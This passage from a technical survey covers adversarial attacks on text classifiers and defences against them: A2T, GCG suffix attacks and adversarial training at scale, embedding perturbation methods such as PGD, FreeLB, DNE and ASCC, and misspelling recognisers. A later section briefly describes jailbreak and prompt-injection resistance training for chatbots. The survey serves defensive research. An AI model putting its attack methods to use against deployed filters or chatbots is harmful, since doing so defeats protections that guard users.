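A2T applies gradients to word replacement, but only to rank the words. The importance of word $i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to its embedding $e_i$:

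$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_1$$

A2T then replaces the words in that order, taking candidates from a stored list of near neighbours in a synonym embedding, as TextFooler does. It also checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a compact language model that needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking alone cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so gradient ranking accounted for most of the saving.

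Adversarial training with this attack reduced A2T's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, compared with about 30% after data augmentation with back-translation or SSMBA. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, adversarial training reduced the success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%. Clean accuracy rose by up to about half a percentage point in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, and fell slightly for both models on SNLI.

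The source of the replacement words affected clean accuracy. A variant called A2T-MLM takes its candidates from BERT's masked-word predictions, much as BERT-Attack does. Training with it reduced clean accuracy in all eight combinations, for example from 90.3% to 87.9% for BERT on SNLI. BERT's candidates probably change the meaning more often, so the classifier trains on some texts with wrong labels. The attack program's constraints therefore need to be at least as strict in training as in a test.

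### Larger models and appended strings

HotFlip and A2T date from when classifiers had at most a few hundred million parameters. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training on much larger models. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that predicts a class. The Pythia models, a family built for research on scale, had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after this change. The Qwen2.5 models, a more capable family, had 0.5 to 7 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations.

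Howe and colleagues' attack appends a string of 10 tokens to the text and leaves the original words unchanged, unlike the attacks described so far. The main attack program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary string and uses gradients, as HotFlip does, to list promising single-token changes. It tries a batch of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. One string appended to a work email begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A reader would notice this at once, but it doesn't change what the email says, so the correct label stays the same. Howe and colleagues also checked a sample of attacked texts by hand for the tasks where the label could conceivably have changed.

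Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unedited data. From the fourth round, attacked texts could make up at most 80% of these examples. After that, the program favoured texts that were recent or that still gave the model a high loss. The researchers also strengthened the attack over time, from 8 search steps per text in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because the model soon learned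 to resist a weak attack.

On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training, by which time the pool held only 1,000 attacked texts. The test used a fresh attack with 128 search steps, twice the maximum in training. Further rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked texts usually stayed the same or improved.

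This is a far better result than HotFlip's, but the two tasks are not equally hard for a defender. A model can, in principle, learn to ignore a string of unrelated tokens at the end of an email, because the string is easy to tell apart from the rest. In a film review, a word like "graceless" is part of the evidence, so a classifier can't ignore it. The experiment shows that adversarial training can work quickly on large models, but not that it would work as well against synonym swaps.

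### Examples, compute and the attacker's budget

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. This is partly because they were less vulnerable at the start. Within each model family, attack success fell at a similar rate for all sizes, so models with a lower initial attack success rate reached the target sooner.

Larger models nevertheless needed more computation to reach the same level. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the computation for both the attack and the training grows in proportion to the model's size. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each example takes about 1,500 times as much computation. It would have to reach the same level with 1,500 times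 fewer examples to use no more computation than the smallest. The smallest models had at most 60 rounds of training, so the possible saving was far smaller than that.

The defence still took little compute compared with pretraining, the models' original training. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

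Howe and colleagues then asked what happens when the attacker and the defender both spend more. For each model size, they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to a power law:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k \, C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

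The slope $s$ was below 1 for every size tested. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker would need only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times as much compute as before to keep the success rate at 2%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The slope was even lower for types of attack that were not included in training.

This result describes rates of growth and doesn't account for how many texts each side's compute covers. The plot shows the attacker's compute for a single text, whereas the defender trains once and the protection applies to every text that arrives. A spammer who sends a million different messages has to repeat the search many times, unless one string works on all of them. The attacker in these experiments also has the model's weights, which someone writing to a private spam filter normally lacks.

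For the same amount of compute used for defence, attackers needed more compute against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. This extrapolates beyond the models they tested and assumes that attack programs do not improve, though defenders could also gain from a more efficient method than GCG for producing training examples.

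### Protection against other word substitutions

A developer rarely knows which attack program an adversary will use. The A2T experiments include a direct test of this, since the paper attacks its A2T-trained classifiers with four other word-substitution programs. Besides TextFooler and BAE, these are PWWS, which takes replacements from the dictionary WordNet, and PSO, which takes them from HowNet, a database of word meanings. These are the success rates against BERT before and after training with A2T:

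| Attack in the test | IMDB | Film-review sentences | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

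Nearly every rate fell, but many of the reductions were too small to be useful. Protection carried over well on long film reviews but hardly at all on single sentences and SNLI pairs. A2T's strict similarity rules may partly explain this, because TextFooler and PWWS can make replacements that A2T never produced in training.

A2T training looks much more effective when the model is tested on old edits instead of new attacks. On IMDB, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler edits that had fooled the ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the new model directly, it still succeeded 66% of the time.

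### Moving the string, inserting a sentence

Howe and colleagues tested whether training against GCG also protects models from other attacks that append strings. Models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a 25-token string one token at a time. Training on random strings helped much less. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained little.

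Howe and colleagues then kept the attack program the same but moved the string. When it was inserted 90% of the way through the text, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task. Smaller models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. When the string was inserted at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. This test used only one random seed because it required a lot of compute, but the failure appeared on all three tasks they tried.

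This may be because the models had learned to give less weight to the end of a text, rather than to recognise a meaningless string wherever it appears. Spammers could easily get around such a defence by putting the string elsewhere. Varying the string's position during training is the obvious remedy, but these experiments did not test it.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared a wider range of edits, using models that score texts instead of classifying them. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker sorts those passages, and a reward model rates a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. An attacker wants an irrelevant passage to rank first or a poor reply to outscore a good one.

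The edits fall into two broad groups. One consists of changes to the existing text, such as HotFlip-style token swaps, replacements from a masked language model and simple misspellings. The other consists of insertions, for instance an advertisement placed in a relevant passage. In training, Tamber and colleagues penalised the model whenever an edited text $x'$ scored higher than its original $x$. With $s$ for the model's score, the penalty has the form

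$$\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

They trained a separate model on each kind of edit and one on a combination of token swaps, misspellings, insertions and embedding perturbations. The table gives the average number of steps a token-swap attack needed, up to a limit of 512. A higher number means a more robust model. For inserted sentences, the table gives the share of insertions that raised the text's score.

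| Model and attack | No adversarial training | Trained on token swaps | Trained on insertions | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, token swaps | 16 steps | 18 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
| Retriever, inserted sentence | 31.2% | 30.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Reranker, token swaps | 62 steps | 178 steps | 52 steps | 151 steps |
| Reranker, inserted sentence | 21.1% | 21.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
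| Reward model, token swaps | 94 steps | 258 steps | 142 steps | 272 steps |
| Reward model, inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on token swaps almost tripled the effort needed to attack it with swaps but did not protect it against inserted sentences. Training it on insertions nearly eliminated its errors on inserted sentences but made it slightly easier to attack with swaps. Training the reward model on insertions, however, also gave it some protection against swaps.

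Combined training protected against the widest range of attacks, and performance on unattacked data changed by less than a point for all three models. However, a reranker trained only on token swaps resisted them better than the combined one did. A developer who expects one particular attack may therefore do better to train on that attack alone, but a mixture is safer when the attack is unknown.

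Replacements from a masked language model still succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases even against the models with combined training, although the attack needed more steps than before. Tamber and colleagues allowed an unusually large search, testing 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, and the edited passages often bore little resemblance to the originals. Benchmarks for text classifiers cap the share of words changed, which would rule out many of these edits.

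The results also come from scoring models, where an inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises the score at all. With a classifier, an insertion causes an error only if it changes the label, so the rates in the table don't predict how often an inserted sentence would fool a spam filter. The lack of transfer between swaps and insertions is more likely to apply to classifiers, since Howe and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers just by moving a string from the end of a text to the beginning.

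## Adversarial training on word embeddings

A developer can avoid the slow search for edits by perturbing the text's embeddings instead of the text itself. Embeddings are continuous, like pixel values, so a few gradient steps can replace the search. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### From a search to a gradient step

Let $X$ be the matrix of a text's embeddings, with one row per token, and let $\delta$ be a matrix of the same size that the training program adds to it. The objective has the same form as for edited text, but the inner maximisation now runs over $\delta$:

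$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$. For a single vector, this is its length, or L2 norm. The budget $\epsilon$ covers the whole text, so the program can concentrate the perturbation on one word or spread it over many.

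A logistic classifier, for example, multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get a margin $m$. It then gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. With weights (2, −1), an input of (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.80 and a probability of 0.69. If the correct label is positive, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.80})$, or 0.37.

Suppose the budget is 0.3. The margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, and the weight vector has a length of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the worst perturbation is

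$$\delta = -0.3 \times \frac{(2, -1)}{\sqrt{5}} \approx (-0.27,\; 0.13)$$

This moves the input to about (0.23, 0.33) and lowers the margin by 0.3 × 2.24 = 0.67, to 0.13. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.63. The training step then changes the weights to reduce the loss at the perturbed point.

One step finds the exact maximum here because the margin is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient $g$ after each:

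$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

Each step has length $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever a step makes it longer than that. With a step size of 0.2, the first step in the example lowers the margin to 0.35. The second would bring the length of $\delta$ to 0.4, so the projection shortens it to 0.3 and the margin ends at 0.13 again.

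PGD became the standard method for training robust image classifiers after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The version in that paper uses only the sign of each gradient entry, whereas the text version above uses the gradient's direction.

### One step, to improve accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to text by perturbing the word embeddings with a single step of length $\epsilon$. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They added the loss on the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss, so the classifier trained on both the original and perturbed versions of each text.

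Miyato and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from making the perturbation irrelevant by enlarging its embeddings. If the logistic classifier's inputs grow tenfold and its weights shrink tenfold, the margin stays at 0.80, but a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers it by only 0.07. A network that learns its own embeddings can make the same change without becoming any more robust. To prevent this, they rescaled the embeddings so that each entry had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training texts.

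A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's own predicted probabilities, then trains the classifier to change them less. This allowed Miyato and colleagues to use 50,000 unlabelled IMDB reviews alongside the 25,000 labelled ones. These are the error rates on unedited reviews:

| Training method | Error rate |
|---|---|
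| Ordinary training | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all texts | 6.78% |
| Adversarial training, labelled texts | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial training, all texts | 5.91% |

Random noise helps less because it rarely points in a harmful direction. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and each embedding in this experiment had 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000. With that many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Random noise typically changes the loss by about $1/\sqrt{61{,}000}$, or 0.4%, of the change caused by a perturbation of the same length along the gradient.

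The training also rearranged the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because both adjectives fit the same sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. However, on short film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the few labelled ones.

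In "Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification", Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow perturbed word embeddings during training to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not propose the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They did not test the classifier against adversarial edits.

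### FreeLB

PGD with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes to build one perturbation, where ordinary training needs one pass per update. Each backward pass can also produce the gradients for the model's weights at almost no extra cost, but PGD discards them until the last perturbation is ready. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, put them to use. For each batch of texts, their method works as follows:

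1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed embeddings, which gives gradients for both the perturbation and the weights.
3. Add the weight gradients, divided by $K$, to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation one step uphill and project it back inside the budget.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once with the total.

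The classifier therefore trains on the average loss at $K$ points along the path, from the random start to nearly the worst point found:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)$$

This has the same effect as a batch $K$ times as large, hence the name FreeLB, short for "free large-batch". An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation targets weights that have already changed. FreeLB avoids this by holding the weights fixed until all $K$ steps are done.

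Dropout causes a similar mismatch. It switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, and if the selection changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same selection for all $K$ steps. On RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing selections, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a fixed selection.

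Zhu and colleagues also aimed for better results on ordinary text rather than security. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of a large RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8. They tested robustness only to perturbed embeddings, which doesn't show how the model would respond to a synonym. On RTE, the worst perturbation they could find in a small region raised the loss by a median of 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD and 0.00030 after FreeLB.

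### Vectors that match no word

Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because perturbing embeddings can produce inputs that no text can. This holds only if the ball of allowed perturbations contains the embeddings of the words that an attacker would substitute, and a small ball may contain none of them.

In the rescaled embeddings used by Miyato and colleagues, each of the 256 numbers has a variance of 1, so two words drawn at random from the training texts are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 23$ apart. A perturbation budget of 5 worked well in their experiments. Even if all of it went to one word, that word's embedding would move less than a quarter of the way to a typical other word. Spread evenly over a 239-word review, the budget would move each word by about 0.3. Synonyms are closer together than random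 pairs, but nearly all the perturbed points the classifier trains on lie in the empty space between words.

Wang and Lin report that researchers often blame this mismatch for the limited success of PGD and FreeLB as defences. The perturbations may still help, because if the loss stays low in every direction around a word, it is more likely to be low at a nearby synonym. But most directions lead to no word, so much of the training teaches the classifier to resist inputs it will never receive. HotFlip's results on AG News fit this account, since training on real character changes protected the classifier considerably better than perturbing its character embeddings.

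### Staying among the synonyms

Two later methods keep the perturbation in the region spanned by a word and its synonyms. If the synonym set of "dull" contains "boring", "tedious" and "flat", the program can replace the embedding of "dull" with any weighted average of the four embeddings:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_j w_j \, v_j, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

All such averages form the convex hull of the four points. The hull contains every allowed replacement because, for example, a weight of 1 on "flat" gives exactly the embedding of "flat". It is also the smallest convex region that contains them all, whereas a ball large enough to reach the farthest synonym includes much unrelated space. The program can still use gradients by applying them to the weights. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the search can't leave the hull.

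Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) call their version DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. It draws the starting weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The developer can set the distribution to favour points near a single word or near the middle of the hull. The program then takes several gradient steps to increase the loss and trains on every point along the way.

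DNE also samples when it classifies a text. It makes 16 copies, moves each word's embedding to a random point in the hull of that word's synonyms, and averages the 16 predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "dull" with "flat", the classifier will sample around "flat", whose synonyms might include "level", which is unrelated to "dull". To account for this, DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms in the training hull, usually with lower weights.

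Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and attacked each version with a genetic algorithm on IMDB. Accuracy under attack was 75.4% with the full method. It fell by 45.0 points without the synonyms of synonyms, 34.6 without the gradient search and 9.4 without the averaging over copies. It fell by 12.8 points when each training step updated only the original word's embedding instead of those of the whole synonym set. Updating the whole set together keeps the synonyms' embeddings close to one another during training.

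For an LSTM on IMDB, DNE raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 88.2%. Its lead was smaller on BERT, a stronger model. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, BERT's accuracy under attack was 61.6% with DNE and 58.2% with adversarial training on edited text.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, address the points inside the hull that still match no word. Their method, ASCC, lets the gradient search choose the weights but penalises it for spreading them out. The penalty is the entropy of the weights:

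$$H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \ln w_j$$

The entropy is 0 if one word has all the weight and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if four words share it equally, so the penalty pushes the search towards real words. Under the PWWS attack, a convolutional network trained with ASCC had an accuracy of 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with the penalty strength that Dong and colleagues chose. They warn that too strong a penalty keeps the search from finding damaging perturbations.

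They compared ASCC with perturbations in an L2 ball and with a word-level version of HotFlip. They tried several radii for the ball and reported the best. These are the results for an LSTM on IMDB:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| L2 ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Word-level HotFlip | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

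The large gap between the ball and the other two methods supports the objection that most perturbed vectors match no word. HotFlip's score also suggests that much of ASCC's benefit comes from limiting the search to synonyms, and less from searching the continuous space between them.

ASCC's embeddings kept some of this protection when reused in a new model. Dong and colleagues put them into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the rest of the network normally. The LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. ASCC reduced clean accuracy much more on BERT, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while raising accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

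Both methods depend on the defender's synonym set. In both papers, the attacker drew replacements from the same lists the defender had trained on, so every allowed word was a corner of a hull used in training. Real attackers can use other words, and both defences were much weaker when Li and colleagues withheld the attacker's list in their benchmark. No fixed list can contain every replacement that BERT-Attack might pick, and a hull of synonyms does not cover misspellings or inserted sentences.

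### How far the perturbation should reach

PGD and FreeLB need no synonym set, so they would be more convenient if they protected as well. Li and colleagues suspected that developers were using balls that were far too small. A typical limit was 0.01 for the whole text, which, spread evenly over a 44-word news item, moves each word by about 0.0015. They trained BERT on AG News with larger limits and attacked each model with TextFooler and BERT-Attack:

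| Method | Norm limit | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

With the smallest limit, PGD was barely more accurate under TextFooler than undefended BERT, which scored 19.1%. Raising the limit to 1 roughly doubled PGD's accuracy under this attack and increased FreeLB's by half, while clean accuracy changed by half a point or less. But under BERT-Attack, FreeLB did no better with a large limit than with a small one, and the differences between its three scores are within or close to the margin of error for 1,000 texts.

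Removing the limit altogether gave exactly the same results as setting it to 1, because the perturbation never grew that long. Each step has length $\alpha$, so a perturbation that starts near zero satisfies

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \leq t\alpha$$

after $t$ steps. Once the limit exceeds this bound, only the step size and the number of steps determine how far the search can go.

Li and colleagues therefore dropped the projection from FreeLB and increased the number of steps. The resulting method, FreeLB++, had the highest accuracy under TextFooler of the eleven defences in their benchmark. On AG News, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit. FreeLB++ probably peaks later because it averages the loss over the whole path, including the mild perturbations near the start, whereas PGD trains only on the end point. The extra steps require much more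 computation, since 30 steps take 30 forward and backward passes for each weight update.

Beyond the peak, accuracy fell both with and without an attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed embeddings no longer resemble the original text, so the classifier trains on inputs unlike any it will see in use. The labels may also become wrong. With a budget of 0.5, the perturbation in the logistic example moves the input to about (0.05, 0.42), where the margin is −0.32. If a truly negative text lies near that point, the classifier is trained to give both labels to nearly the same input. More generally, if two texts with different labels are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, the balls around them overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both correctly.

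Clean accuracy peaked at only 5 steps for both methods, so a developer who uses it to choose the number of steps will choose too few to maximize robustness.

The number of steps may also help explain some weak results in the 2025 benchmark by Wang and Lin. They set the limit to 1 but took 5 steps of length 0.03 from a starting perturbation of about 0.05, so the perturbation could grow to only about 0.2. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.6% to 8.7% with PGD and 8.6% with FreeLB. For RoBERTa, it rose from 7.8% to 8.8% with PGD and fell to 6.4% with FreeLB. Wang and Lin attribute the small gains to overfitting to particular attack patterns. Their experiment doesn't show whether 30 steps would have done better on such short texts.

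### Large language models

Researchers have since applied embedding perturbations to much larger models, mostly to chatbots, which they train to refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. They do this, again, because searching through text takes so much computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses PGD to perturb the embeddings of a harmful request instead of searching for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), work from 2024 found that this considerably improved robustness to attacks made of real text and took orders of magnitude less computation than training on such attacks.

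*MixAT* (2025) applies the old objection to these models, noting that most perturbed embeddings correspond to no valid text. It finds that training on such embeddings gives limited protection against a varied set of text attacks, so it combines them with reworded prompts during training.

In tests by Tamber and colleagues, PGD training did not reliably protect scoring models against inserted content. This is expected, because the perturbation shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the text and never adds new tokens.

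*SecPO* (2026) trains a chatbot to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot is supposed to process. One experiment, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, added ten freely adjustable embeddings to each training example, starting from those of common words such as "the" and "of". Its six configurations varied the position of the added embeddings and the amount of search. After this training, attacks succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. That baseline left little room for improvement, and the comparison covers only one model, but none of the six configurations justified replacing text with embeddings. The rest of the paper's experiments use text attacks, partly because a real attacker can supply only text.

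## Correcting misspelt and disguised words

Pruthi and colleagues filter out misspellings by putting a word recogniser $W$ in front of the classifier $C$, so the label of a text $x$ is $C(W(x))$. If $W$ turns "A dlul film with a clmusy plot" back into "A dull film with a clumsy plot", the classifier receives the original review and the attack fails. The developer trains the two parts separately, so one recogniser can serve several classifiers. The recogniser can also learn from unlabelled text, because a program can misspell ordinary sentences for it to restore.

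A recogniser can correct a damaged word only if it can tell that the word is damaged and the damaged form still identifies the original. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of each failure. Deleting the "l" from "place" leaves "pace", which is also a word, so the spelling gives no sign of damage. Deleting the "e" from "mess" leaves "mss", which is clearly misspelt but could stand for "mess", "mass" or "miss". In both cases, only the surrounding words can show what the writer meant.

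### Recognising words from jumbled letters

People can read "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with little trouble, and psychologists have found that jumbled letters slow readers most at the start of a word. Sakaguchi and colleagues built their word recogniser on this finding. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "University" becomes a "U", a "y", and two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v. An LSTM reads these representations in order and picks the most likely word at each position from a 10,000-word vocabulary, so neighbouring words influence its choice.

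Swapping inner letters doesn't change this representation, so "Uinervtisy" and "University" are represented identically. So are "trial" and "trail", which the recogniser can tell apart only by context. Adding or deleting an inner letter changes one count by one.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the recogniser on random typing errors in a standard corpus of English. It restored 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% with an added letter and 85.7% with a missing letter. Enchant, an ordinary spell checker, restored 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%, respectively. Pruthi and colleagues object that this test covered only words in the recogniser's vocabulary. A recogniser could score 100% on such a test by learning only a few words, and an attacker would target the words it doesn't know.

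### What to do with an unknown word

When the recogniser cannot match a string to any word in its vocabulary, it outputs "unknown", and the developer has to decide what the classifier should receive. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

- Pass-through sends the string on unchanged. A rare name survives, but so does a misspelling that the attacker chose.
- The neutral word replaces the string with "a", which is about equally common in every class.
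- The background model is a second recogniser, trained on a larger and more general collection of text, which tries to identify the word.

Their main recogniser learned from about 8,500 film-review sentences, and the background model, which had a vocabulary of 78,470 words, learned from 54,000 longer IMDB reviews. They then put a random typo into every word of four or more letters in the test sentences, except very common words. The system got 6.9% of words wrong with the background model, 10.2% with pass-through and 10.6% with the neutral word. The best free spell checker they found, After the Deadline, got 11.2% wrong. The background model alone got 8.7% wrong, so the main recogniser's training on film-review sentences helped even though its vocabulary was smaller.

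### Three kinds of defence on one task

Pruthi and colleagues also compared the filters with data augmentation and adversarial training under the same attack. The attacker could add, delete or swap inner letters, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. For one edit, the attacker tried every allowed change to the sentence. For two edits, it kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tried every second edit. This search is greedy, so the two-edit figures may overstate robustness.

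For augmentation, they gave BERT an equal number of extra training sentences with one random edit each. For adversarial training, they kept renewing the edits until accuracy under attack stopped improving. These are the accuracies on single film-review sentences:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
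| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Augmentation and adversarial training barely helped here, and under two edits both left BERT less accurate than with no defence. The trained classifiers made few errors on the edited sentences they had seen but failed when the attacker misspelt other words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the recogniser does better because it is trained more directly, on the correct word for each misspelling, whereas the classifier is trained only on whether the whole sentence is positive or negative.

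Edits that changed the correct label probably explain little of these figures. In a small check, human readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unedited ones.

However, the test's rules favoured the recogniser, because the attacker could not change a word's first or last letter, the two letters whose positions the recogniser records. Swaps were especially easy to resist. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy stayed at 88.3% under one or two swaps but fell to 78.0% under one added letter and 74.0% under two. *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks* (Murali, 2020) reports a similar recovery on SNLI, where accuracy after two swaps was 86.3% with a semi-character recogniser and 49.6% without. Those swaps were placed at random, so the result is weak evidence about edits an attacker chooses.

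### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

The background model made the fewest recognition errors, yet the neutral word gave higher accuracy under attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the share of distinct outputs that an attacker can induce. If $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ are the edited versions of a sentence $s$, then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs the classifier receives for } s'_1, \dots, s'_n}{n}\right]$$

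Suppose an attacker has ten misspellings of "clumsy", and the recogniser restores seven and marks three as unknown. With pass-through, the classifier can receive "clumsy" or any of the three misspelt strings, so there are four distinct outputs and the sensitivity is 0.4. With the neutral word, it can receive only "clumsy" or "a", so the sensitivity is 0.2. A background model might restore one of the three unknown strings and turn the others into "classy" and "clumps". It would make two errors, compared with three for the neutral word, but it would produce three distinct outputs instead of two, and "classy" may well turn a negative review into a positive one.

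The measurements for BERT show the same pattern:

| Fallback | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy under one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

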